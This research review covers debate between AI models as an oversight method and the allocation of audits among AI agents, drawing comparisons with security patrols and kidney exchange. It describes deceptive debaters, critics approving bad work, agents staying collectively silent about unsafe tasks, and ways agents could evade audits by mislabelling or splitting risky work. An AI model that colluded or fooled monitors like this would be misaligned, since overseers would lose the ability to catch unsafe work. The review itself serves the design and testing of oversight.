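Since 2018, researchers have studied debate with perfect players, search algorithms, student debaters, crowd workers and several generations of language models. Comparing results across these groups shows which early conclusions held up.

### What perfect players can achieve

Irving and colleagues add one turn at a time to show why debate helps a limited judge. A judge working alone can answer only the questions it can solve quickly. If an agent offers an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose evidence is quick to check. If a second agent can attack that evidence, the judge only has to check whether the attack succeeds.

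Let *H* be the judge's quick check, *q* the question, *x* the first agent's statement and *y* the reply. With one agent, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some statement passes the check. With two, it can settle questions of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that some statement passes whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

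For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts has to be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has only added up pairs of counts and checked that one number.

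This argument assumes that Bob always finds the false half, that the question splits into parts the judge can check, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The last assumption matters more as debates get longer. A judge who makes a mistake in 2% of steps has only a 65% chance of completing 21 steps without one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for such mistakes in its guarantees for a person questioning a single model. Anyone using those guarantees has to specify how often a check lets a false claim through and how often people carry out the check incorrectly.

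### Pixels instead of arguments

In the image experiment, Irving and colleagues trained the judge on a few randomly chosen pixels from each digit. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels. One always argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to one digit | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
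| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The headline figure of 88.9% comes from the version in which the liar had to name a digit in advance and the judge compared only the two named digits. In the other version, the liar won if the judge preferred any wrong digit. This second version is the fairer comparison with random pixels because the judge faced the same ten-way question in both. Its gain with six pixels was 15 points, compared with 29.5 when the liar had to commit, so about half of the headline gain depends on that commitment. Later experiments kept the commitment rule by giving each debater a fixed answer to defend.

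The players were highly idealised. They relied on a search algorithm rather than learning to debate. Before each move, the algorithm ran 10,000 simulated continuations and used the judge itself to score them. A debater cannot test thousands of arguments on the person who will decide the case, but might be able to test them on a model judge if it had a copy of the model.

The players also couldn't make false statements, because a revealed pixel is always a true fact about the image. They could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show. The liar still benefited from a rule that players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, because an honest player couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have a stroke. Successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

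### When the truth wins in a formal game

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel experiment into a general game they could analyse mathematically. The world is a list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. In each round, each debater truthfully reveals one feature. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

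If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the correct answer wins, because the honest debater can reveal all of the features without help. With one more feature than rounds, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose two debaters argue about whether a machine works, and it works only if all ten of its parts are sound. The judge initially gives each part an even chance of being sound. All ten are sound, but in three rounds the honest debater can show only three. This raises the judge's belief that the machine works from 0.1% to 0.8%, and the honest debater would have to show all ten to win. The opponent, who says the machine is broken, wins without offering any relevant evidence.

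Kovařík and Carey describe two other ways the honest debater can lose. Some questions, such as whether the number of sound parts is even, can't be settled until every fact is known. On others, a liar can keep raising problems that look serious but have an explanation, and the honest debater must spend a turn explaining each one.

Debates work better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, because the judge can then measure the strength of each one in log-odds and add them up. But a short debate can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, the truth has ten arguments of strength 1, and the false answer has three of strength 2. All the arguments together total 10 − 6 = 4 in favour of the truth, which corresponds to a belief of 98%. After three rounds, however, the judge has heard three arguments from each side, so the total is 3 − 6 = −3 and the judge's belief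 in the truth is only 5%. It reaches 50% after six rounds and 98% after ten.

More rounds eventually help here because the judge lacks only information. The scripted judge that sides with the honest debater 45% of the time errs for a different reason, and more rounds make its verdicts worse. To predict whether longer debates will help, a researcher has to find out which kind of judge they have.

The formal game also suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If changing who speaks last makes a large difference, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. The image experiment is consistent with this. With four pixels and a liar who didn't have to commit to an answer, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second but only 51.0% when moving first. When the liar had to commit, the gap shrank from 17 points to 3, and the honest player won far more often overall.

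### People arguing, people judging

The first tests with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw short quotes that professional writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw the quotes along with the writers' arguments. Workers did best when they saw the quotes without the arguments.

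One possible reason was that the writers had never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also picked the better-performing half of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time when they saw only the quotes. The difference was not statistically significant.

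Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of stories in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* but never let the judges read them. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, had the full text and could show short quotes that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The comparison wasn't fully controlled, since the debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies in June.

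When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the benefit disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. It was also less persuasive than human consultants when defending a wrong answer, fooling the judge 13% of the time compared with their 40%. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

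This result shows the danger of testing a protocol by telling a model to act out misaligned behaviour. A researcher who had tested consultancy only with GPT-4 would have thought it about as safe as debate. Skilled human liars were probably a better stand-in for a future deceptive system than the AI models of the time.

### Better model debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden stories and verified quotes but used stronger model debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive one. This time debate did better than consultancy with both human and model judges.

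| Year | Debaters | Judges | Could judges read the story? | Debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People | People | Yes, briefly | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotes only) |
| 2023 | People | People | No | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | No | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | People | No | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | No | 76% | 54% (consultancy) |

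More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. So in this setting, it was easier for models to argue for the truth than for a lie, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to maths, coding, logic and images. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, debate offered little benefit over asking the judge directly on tasks where the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

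### How much hidden evidence explains

The obvious explanation for these mixed results is that debate helps when the debaters have evidence the judge can't see. A judge who can't read the story learns a lot from almost any quote. Parrish and colleagues' judges could read some of the story, and even the comparison group had the best quotes, so the arguments could add much less.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges were right 60% of the time without help, and model judges 48%. Debate raised both by 28 points. A single consultant with access to the story, despite lying half of the time, raised human accuracy by 18 points but model accuracy by only 6. As a rough estimate, then, people got most of the benefit from having any informed adviser, and adding an opponent raised their accuracy by another 10 points.

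Hidden evidence alone can't account for those 10 points, because consultants could quote from the story too. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. But in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote it. This advantage depends on evidence being hidden from the judge, so it should shrink when the judge can see everything.

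It also matters whether the quotes are genuine. Khan and colleagues restrict their conclusion to debates with verified evidence, because a lying debater could otherwise invent a different story without the judge being able to tell. Verified quotes give the judge evidence that debaters cannot make up, as the pixels did in the image experiment.

Part of the gap between debate and consultancy also arises because the experiments made consultants lie half of the time. Michael and colleagues' judges were correct about 60% of the time with a dishonest consultant, which implies about 88% with an honest one. If consultants had been honest 80% of the time and judges had trusted them as much as before, accuracy would have been about 82%, close to the 84% for debate. A company whose model is usually right should therefore expect a smaller advantage from debate than these experiments found, though its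 judges might become too trusting.

### Debate when the judge sees everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed both of these advantages in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. Neither copy has to defend an answer it considers wrong, and in the consultancy condition the proposer argues for its own solution.

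They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct answers and how well it recognises incorrect ones, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge does its own check: consultancy | Judge does its own check: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
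| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two results are consistent with no effect, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points.

Elasky and colleagues found that the three successful pairings had two things in common. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check instead of just repeating it. Neither was true of the other two pairings. (The table's figures for checking come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.)

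Being better at checking answers than at producing them isn't enough to make a critic helpful, since this was true of all five debater models and two of them didn't help.

The best evidence for the first condition comes from changing only the judge. Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from the first pairing to the larger Qwen model. It scored 11 points higher than the smaller judge on consultancies but almost the same on debates, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt had a similar effect, cutting the gain to 7.3 points. Debate seems to bring the judge up to roughly the critic's level, so the gain depends on the judge's starting level.

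The second condition is harder to establish. In the pairings where judges didn't check, the critic's verdicts were no better than the judge's own, so these results can't show what happens when a judge ignores a good critic or blindly copies one. In the three successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic, about as well as it would have done by copying every one of the critic's verdicts.

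None of these critics had been told to mislead anyone, but a judge must check the critic's verdict if the critic might be dishonest. If a critic deliberately approves its partner's bad work, a judge that copies the critic will approve it too, while one that checks might notice the problem.

Even honest critics shared some of the proposer's blind spots. They mostly erred by failing to object to wrong answers, as one would expect when two copies of the same model make correlated errors.

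In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the critic's opening statement, so the rebuttals made little difference. The scripted simulation's prediction that more rounds help has now failed with model judges in two studies, this one and Kenton and colleagues'. It might still hold for people. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, but nobody knows how many of those verdicts a second round would have corrected.

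### An audit before deployment

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between critic and judge before relying on debate. An overseer could do this in five steps:

1. Collect tasks with known answers that resemble the real work, and have the overseen model attempt them.
2. Have the judge mark each attempt as correct or incorrect without any help.
3. Have the critic do the same. If it does no better than the judge, debate is unlikely to be worth the cost.
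4. Run the debates and read a sample of the judge's reasoning, looking for cases where it tests an objection itself.
5. Include some objections that are false and some approvals of bad work, and count how often the judge goes along with them.

The fifth step goes beyond what Elasky and colleagues tested, but it is the only one that imitates a dishonest critic.

A moderate sample can be enough. If only the critic is right on 15% of tasks and only the judge is right on 5%, the critic is 10 points more accurate, and about 155 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The required sample grows quickly as the gap shrinks, but debate also has less to offer when the gap is smaller.

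The audit's main weakness is that it needs known answers. A critic that beats the judge on programming problems may not beat it on research proposals, where nobody can run a test to see who was right. Elasky and colleagues leave debate on such tasks as an untested hypothesis and note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The audit is therefore more useful for ruling debate out than for approving it.

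### Can a model stand in for a human judge?

Khan and colleagues' results give some support to using model judges. Both human and model judges were most accurate with debate, less accurate with consultancy and least accurate with no help. Their accuracy levels differed, though, and debate's advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large for model judges as for people.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues found less agreement. They asked about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The setup had no hidden story or verified quotes. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

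Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (*p* = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The study had 507 participants in five conditions. Judging from the percentages, about 90 of them were probably in this debate condition, too few to be sure how much debate helped. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, and because the judges started below 50%, a debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The final difference between debate and consultancy was also about nine points, little more than one standard error.

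With model judges, the effect of debate depended on the model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Most of the larger models already knew the answers, so they weren't in the same position as a person who doesn't know them.

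Carro and colleagues tried to create that position by telling the models what to believe. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy to 52%, fairly close to that of the people. But the average combined judges given a correct belief, who were right 91% of the time, with judges given a false one, who were right 13% of the time. After the debate, the judges given a false belief were right only 8% of the time. The researchers had prompted the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so the judges may have been following instructions rather than weighing evidence.

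Khan and colleagues' model judges had no information about what happened in the stories, while Carro and colleagues' judges were instructed to ignore information they had. This difference may explain why the two studies disagree. A model is probably a better substitute for an uninformed person when researchers withhold the information than when they instruct the model to ignore it.

Model panels also behaved differently from human ones. Carro and colleagues recorded people's verdicts before and after a group discussion of the debate, and accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Whether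 discussion favoured the correct answer or the wrong one therefore depended on who was on the panel.

A model judge can also be a poor substitute for a human judge because it is more accurate. Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025 that model judges with human-like personas were more accurate than people at assessing controversial claims after a debate. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided the same court cases as human judges and applied precedent more accurately than they did. Its decisions were closer to those of law students than to those of the judges.

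How closely model judges agree with people depends on the dataset. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares model and human judges using κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On one dataset, the best model reached 0.753 and people reached 0.920. On another, where people often disagreed among themselves, the model's 0.620 was slightly above their 0.562. Even the stronger models sometimes changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was reversed.

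A more accurate model judge can make a protocol look either less or more useful than it would be for human overseers. If the judge already answers 90% of the questions correctly without debate, debate can add little, and a researcher may reject a protocol that would have helped people. If the judge is better than people at spotting bad arguments, the researcher may approve a protocol under which those arguments still mislead people.

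## Allocating audits: what carries over from scripted agents

The research on debate is about checking one answer at a time. An overseer with hundreds of agents doesn't have time to check everything, so it also has to decide whose work to check. Casheekar and Tangirala study this decision in a game simple enough to analyse exactly. Two older fields, security patrols and kidney exchange, show what can happen when a plan for allocating something scarce is used with real participants.

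### Why a team can stay silent when reporting pays

In the game, several agents witness each task, and any one of them can stop it by reporting. Each agent makes one choice, to report or stay silent, for all the tasks it witnesses. The team shares a single reward for completed tasks, whether or not the tasks are safe. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work, even if another witness reported it.

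As before, *B* is the total value of the tasks, *k* the number of witnesses per task and *D* the total expected cost of silence, which is mostly fines. Suppose every agent runs the same policy and stays silent with probability *p*, independently of the others. A task goes ahead only if all *k* witnesses are silent, which has probability *p*ᵏ. The team's expected reward is therefore

*J*(*p*) = *Bp*ᵏ − *Dp*.

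With *B* = 1, *D* = 1.5 and *k* = 4, a team that is always silent earns −0.5 and a team that always reports earns 0, so a perfect optimiser would report. But a learner changes its behaviour a little at a time, so it moves towards reporting only if a small change raises its reward. If a silent team lowers *p* from 100% to 99%, it loses about 4% of its tasks, because each has four witnesses who might now report, but avoids only 1% of its fines. Its reward falls from −0.5 to about −0.524, and training pushes it back towards silence.

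The slope of the reward, *kBp*^(*k* − 1) − *D*, is zero at the threshold given earlier, about 0.72 here, where the reward is at the bottom of a valley at about −0.81. A team that starts above 0.72 increases its reward by moving toward silence, and one that starts below it does so by moving toward reporting. Larger fines remove the valley only once *D* reaches *kB*, which is 4 in this example, although any *D* above 1 makes reporting the best policy.

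Now suppose all the agents act on a single shared draw, so that they report together or stay silent together. Each task then goes ahead with probability *p* instead of *p*ᵏ, and the reward becomes

*J*(*p*) = (*B* − *D*)*p*.

Lowering *p* from 100% to 99% now loses 1% of the tasks and avoids 1% of the fines, for a net gain of 0.005, so the valley is gone. This fits the earlier result that trained teams recovered from silence in all 48 runs with a shared draw and in none of the 48 without one.

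The formula assumes that agents know the exact slope of the reward. The trained networks had to estimate the slope from samples, but the formula still predicted their behaviour well. When Casheekar and Tangirala reset shared networks so that they were silent 95% or 75% of the time, the slope at the starting point correctly predicted where they ended up in 140 of 144 runs.

The valley also depends on what triggers the fine. Suppose a task is worth 1, each of two witnesses stays silent with probability *p*, and the fines total 1.5 if both are silent. If the auditor fines silence itself, the reward is *p*² − 1.5*p*, and a team that starts with *p* above 0.75 becomes silent. If the auditor imposes the same total fine only when the task goes ahead, the reward is *p*² − 1.5*p*² = −0.5*p*², and every small step towards reporting raises it. Casheekar and Tangirala showed this only for two witnesses,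 so it might not hold in larger games. A simulation that specifies its penalties only by their expected size would miss the difference.

### Where to put the audits

Giving each witness its own policy creates another way for witnesses to stop being silent. Suppose one task worth 1 has four witnesses who learn separately, and the auditor's total expected cost is again limited to 1.5.

If the auditor spreads this evenly, each witness faces a penalty of 0.375 for staying silent. A witness that reports while the others stay silent avoids that penalty but loses the team a task worth 1, so no witness has a reason to report first. If the auditor instead puts 1.2 on one witness and 0.1 on each of the other three, the first witness does better by reporting, whatever the others do. Its report stops the task, so the other three gain nothing by staying silent, and a penalty of 0.1 is enough to make them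 report too.

Casheekar and Tangirala turn this into a general test. An allocation passes if one group of agents has enough at stake to start reporting whatever the others do, another group follows once the first group's tasks have stopped, and so on until every group reports. They compared an allocation that passes with two that don't on 24 random witness patterns, each with 64 agents and 128 tasks. No two witnesses of the same task shared a network. All the teams had learned to stay silent before the audits began.

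| Allocation (equal cost) | Unsafe tasks completed | Runs that recovered | Unsafe tasks completed, 4× budget | Runs that recovered, 4× budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the step-by-step test | 57.4% | 22 of 192 | 15.1% | 135 of 192 |
| Deters every possible coalition | 99.6% | 0 of 192 | 16.2% | 132 of 192 |
| Same probability for every agent | 99.98% | 0 of 192 | 42.1% | 101 of 192 |

The second allocation minimises what any group of agents can gain by staying silent together, which is a natural aim if the agents are optimisers. The first and second allocations differed by 42 points (95% interval 38 to 46). But all three allocations make universal reporting the team's best policy on unsafe tasks, so a researcher who simulated perfect optimisers would have seen no difference between them and might have chosen equal probabilities because they are simple.

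Even the best allocation mostly failed at the original budget, partly because the silent networks almost never reported. Each agent reported about once in 80,000 decisions, so a typical batch of training data had an 82% chance of containing no report on an unsafe task. Without such a report, the learner had no example of the reward for making one.

The ranking also depends on the budget. With four times as much auditing, the first two allocations were only 1.1 points apart (interval −1.7 to 4.1).

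In an earlier set of experiments, 174 of the 390 runs that passed the test at one, two and four times the original budget recovered, compared with none of the 330 that failed it. At eight times the budget, however, 7 of the 16 runs that failed the test recovered. The test is therefore more useful for rejecting an audit plan than for approving one.

Strong audits can also lead teams to stop legitimate tasks. When Casheekar and Tangirala restarted the teams at 95% silence and used four times the budget, the first allocation stopped almost every unsafe task, but in half of the runs the team also stopped almost every legitimate one. Counting only unsafe tasks would have made all of these runs look successful.

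### What copies of a language model might do differently

Casheekar and Tangirala did not test deployed agents, and a team of copies of one language model could break several of the game's assumptions.

The first is that agents act either independently or all together. Copies that receive the same prompt and sample their answers separately resemble the independent case. Copies that follow a decision by one manager resemble the shared draw. Many teams probably fall somewhere in between. If the agents act on a shared draw with probability *s* and independently otherwise, the reward is

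*J*(*p*) = *B*(*sp* + (1 − *s*)*p*ᵏ) − *Dp*,

and the valley disappears only when *D* is at least *B*(*k* − (*k* − 1)*s*). With the numbers above, *s* has to be at least 5/6. Copies that act together half of the time would still get stuck, so a little coordination is not enough.

Acting together also has a drawback. In the game, the tasks in any one situation are all unsafe or all legitimate, so a report can stop everything at once without harm. A real team may be doing both kinds of work at the same time, and would need to report one task without stopping the others.

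A more basic difference is that the game's agents change only because training rewards them. If a company deploys a model without training it further, a fine doesn't alter the model, and audits can affect its behaviour only through what it reads about them. Whether that works depends on how the model responds to prompts rather than on the game's slopes. The models in Huynh and colleagues' experiment mostly ignored changes in risk, which isn't encouraging.

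Language models may also report much more often at the start of training than these networks did. In the example with four witnesses, a starting rate of 30% is high enough that training under the audits would lead the team to report more. An overseer can measure this starting rate before running any audits.

The shared reward might matter less than the game suggests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 incident and found no agent in the transcripts it reviewed that tried to alert a human. Those agents worked on separate tasks and had no team reward. They could also message each other, which agents in the game cannot do. Messages could help agents agree to stay silent or spread one agent's decision to report.

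Finally, the trained agents met the same eight situations repeatedly and learned by trial and error which ones called for a report. This does not test whether an agent would recognise misconduct it had never seen.

### Patrols against people

Researchers who plan security patrols have had longer to find out how real opponents respond. They usually model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a defender commits to a random schedule and an attacker learns about it before choosing a target. The standard solution assumes that the attacker always picks the best target.

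People often misjudge a defender's strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes experiments from 2009 in which James Pita and colleagues let human attackers see only a limited sample of the defender's behaviour. The defence that worked best was designed for attackers with an anchoring bias, meaning that their estimates stayed too close to an initial guess, such as that every target is equally well guarded.

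AI agents that learn about audits from experience would have a similar problem. If an auditor checks 2% of tasks, an agent that has completed 50 tasks has a 36% chance of never having seen an audit. A simulation in which every agent knows the audit rate leaves this out.

A second way to model imperfect attackers is quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey applied to games in 1995. The attacker chooses each target with a probability proportional to exp(*λU*), where *U* is the expected payoff from that target. At *λ* = 0 the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, and as *λ* grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best one. In 2012, Rong Yang, Fernando Ordóñez and Milind Tambe published a method for computing the best patrol against such an attacker.

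In a small example, one patrol boat can guard either of two piers. The defender loses 3 from an unopposed attack on the large pier and 1 from an unopposed attack on the small one. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and an attack on a guarded pier achieves nothing. Against a perfect attacker, the boat should spend 75% of its time at the large pier, so that an attack on either pier has an expected loss of 0.75.

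Against a quantal-response attacker with *λ* = 1, the best share is about 88%. The small pier is now the more attractive target, but the attacker still chooses the large one 37% of the time, and the average loss falls to 0.69. If the attacker is in fact perfect, it always attacks the small pier, and the loss rises to 0.88. In this example, the defender risks an extra loss of 0.13 to reduce the average loss by 0.06.

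Whether to take that risk depends on evidence about the attackers. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports extensive laboratory experiments in which defenders did better when their plans allowed for imperfect attackers, whether novices or security experts played the attackers. The result with experts matters more, since a defence that works only against beginners would be of little use.

These models were then used to plan real patrols. Bo An and colleagues described a patrol planner based on quantal response that the US Coast Guard had deployed by 2013, and Fei Fang and colleagues reported in 2016 on deploying PAWS, an assistant for planning patrols against poachers. But deploying a system doesn't show that it works better than the alternative. *Human-Agent Decision-making* states that only one system from this line of research, TRUSTS, which schedules ticket inspections on public transport,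 had been through a true field evaluation. Earlier systems were meant to prevent terrorism, and researchers couldn't run controlled experiments with real terrorists. At that point, the evidence for planning around imperfect attackers came mainly from laboratory experiments.

An overseer of AI agents has the same difficulty. Agents cut corners often enough for the overseer to compare two audit plans directly, but deliberate sabotage is too rare and too dangerous for that. Unlike the Coast Guard, the overseer must also plan for a new model that may be much better than its predecessor at finding the weakest point, so a plan that exploits the current model's mistakes could become worse than one that assumes perfect play.

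### Planned transplants and completed ones

Kidney exchange is a different kind of allocation problem, but it has years of records to compare with the plans, which audit research lacks. Patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Two or three patient-donor pairs can swap in a cycle, in which either all the operations go ahead or none do. A donor with no particular patient in mind can also start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient. An algorithm chooses the cycles and chains.

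Many kidney-exchange algorithms maximised the number or total value of planned transplants. But *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019) reports that only about 7% of the matches planned between October 2010 and November 2012 by a national US exchange, run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), led to a transplant. Another 49% fell through because a different link in the same cycle or chain had failed. The remaining 44% failed for reasons of their own, such as the result of a final blood test or a patient having already received a kidney elsewhere.

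An algorithm that ignores these failures can choose the wrong swap. If each transplant goes ahead with probability *q*, independently of the others, a two-way swap produces 2*q*² transplants on average and a three-way swap produces 3*q*³. The three-way swap is better only when *q* is above two thirds. At *q* = 0.9, it produces 2.19 transplants, compared with 1.62 for the two-way swap. At *q* = 0.3, which Dickerson and colleagues estimated from blood-test results, it produces 0.08, compared with 0.18.

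They then applied both methods to 161 real sets of patients and donors from the exchange. With *q* = 0.3 for every transplant, taking failures into account raised the expected number of transplants per set from 0.52 to 0.67. The increase was larger, from 0.51 to 1.89, when some transplants were much more likely to fail than others and the algorithm was given data on which ones. These gains are simulated too, and the larger one depends on information that hospitals may not have.

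The share of planned transplants that go ahead varies a lot between programmes. *Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty* (2020) gives a later UNOS estimate of about 15%. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) reports about 69% for the UK's national programme between 2019 and 2023. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) uses a simulated pool modelled on UNOS but lets half of all matches go ahead. That may not matter for its main question of who should get priority, but a forecast of transplant numbers based on that rate would be much too high for UNOS and too low for the UK.

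Even a proof can mislead if its model leaves something out. In *Optimizing Kidney Exchange with Transplant Chains*, Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm proved that, in the most widely used model, chains longer than three bring no extra benefit in large pools. They note that this completely contradicts their results from real exchanges.

### When participants choose what to submit

*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that 62% of US kidney exchange transplants from 2008 to 2014 took place within individual hospitals, outside the three national platforms. This was also a surprise, because the designers of exchanges between hospitals had assumed that a hospital would either take part fully or stay out.

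A hospital that cares only about its own patients has good reason to match its easy pairs internally. Suppose it has two such pairs, each with a patient of blood type A and a donor of type O. Swapping donors between them gives two transplants. If the hospital instead submits both pairs to the largest national platform, each patient has about an 80% chance of a kidney, so the hospital can expect 1.6 transplants for its own patients. Yet the platform could use those two pairs to produce almost 2.7 extra transplants across all hospitals.

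The records suggest that hospitals did keep such pairs. Patients with type O blood can accept only type O kidneys, so giving one to anybody else is usually a waste. The largest platform gave 6.5% of its type O kidneys to patients with other blood types, compared with 22.8% for swaps within hospitals.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the fragmented market loses between 240 and 500 transplants a year, compared with about 800 that take place. This estimate also comes from a simulation, but they built the simulation from the largest platform's data and rules and adjusted the unknown failure rates until its results resembled the platform's records. They reached the lower figure by allowing for several ways the simulation could exaggerate the loss.

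They could also check an earlier theory that each easy pair adds two transplants to a large exchange. They estimated 1.34, partly because the platform failed to match one in five of these pairs. The theory was right that the number is above one, but overstated it by about half.

Replacing cooperative hospitals with selfish ones would not have fixed the model completely. A hospital that wanted as many transplants as possible for its own patients would keep the easy pairs and submit the hard ones. Large hospitals seemed to do something like this. But small hospitals, which can arrange the fewest swaps themselves, were the least likely to join the largest platform. About 30% of hospitals with 50 transplants a year joined it, compared with 80% of those with 250. Fees and paperwork probably put them off, although both are tiny burdens compared with the value of a transplant. Agarwal and colleagues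 conclude that no simple model describes every hospital.

AI agents could similarly influence what an auditor sees, for example by labelling risky work as routine or splitting it into pieces too small to prompt a check. A simulation in which the auditor draws at random from a complete list of tasks would then overestimate how much the audits catch. The overseer can test this by checking a few tasks chosen without using anything the agents wrote about them.

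### What an allocation study should state

A claim such as "auditing 5% of tasks makes agents report one another" is too vague to use. *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (2020) is a better example. It finds that testing around ten possible transplants in advance can more than double the value of the final match, and it states that this result assumes known failure rates and participants who don't act strategically. The hospital records show why the assumption about strategic behavior matters.

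For audits of AI agents, four details matter most.

**Who shares a policy.** The study should report which agents run the same model and learn from the same updates. Casheekar and Tangirala compared teams in which the witnesses of each task had separate networks with teams in which networks of the same sizes were assigned to agents at random. Under audits designed for the teams with separated witnesses, those teams completed 51% of unsafe tasks and the randomly assigned teams completed 85%. The gap shrank to 5 points when the randomly assigned teams had audits designed for them and both kinds of team had twice the budget, so separating the witnesses matters most when audits are scarce.

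An overseer can estimate *s*, the fraction of the time that two copies of an agent share a random draw, by putting both in the same situation many times. If each copy is silent 90% of the time, both will be silent 81% of the time when they act independently and 90% when they always share a draw. A result of 85.5% would mean that *s* is one half. The overseer should estimate *s* separately for each situation, because copies that tend to stay silent on subtle problems and report obvious ones will look coordinated in pooled results even if they act independently.

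In most of Casheekar and Tangirala's experiments, the auditor knew exactly which agents had witnessed each task. When they gave it the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, the share of unsafe tasks completed rose from 51% to 66%. With the wrong witnesses for 25% of tasks, the share was 65%, so the smaller error did about as much harm as the larger one. A study with real models should also report whether the auditor can recognise unsafe work and prove that an agent knew about it, because the game assumes both.

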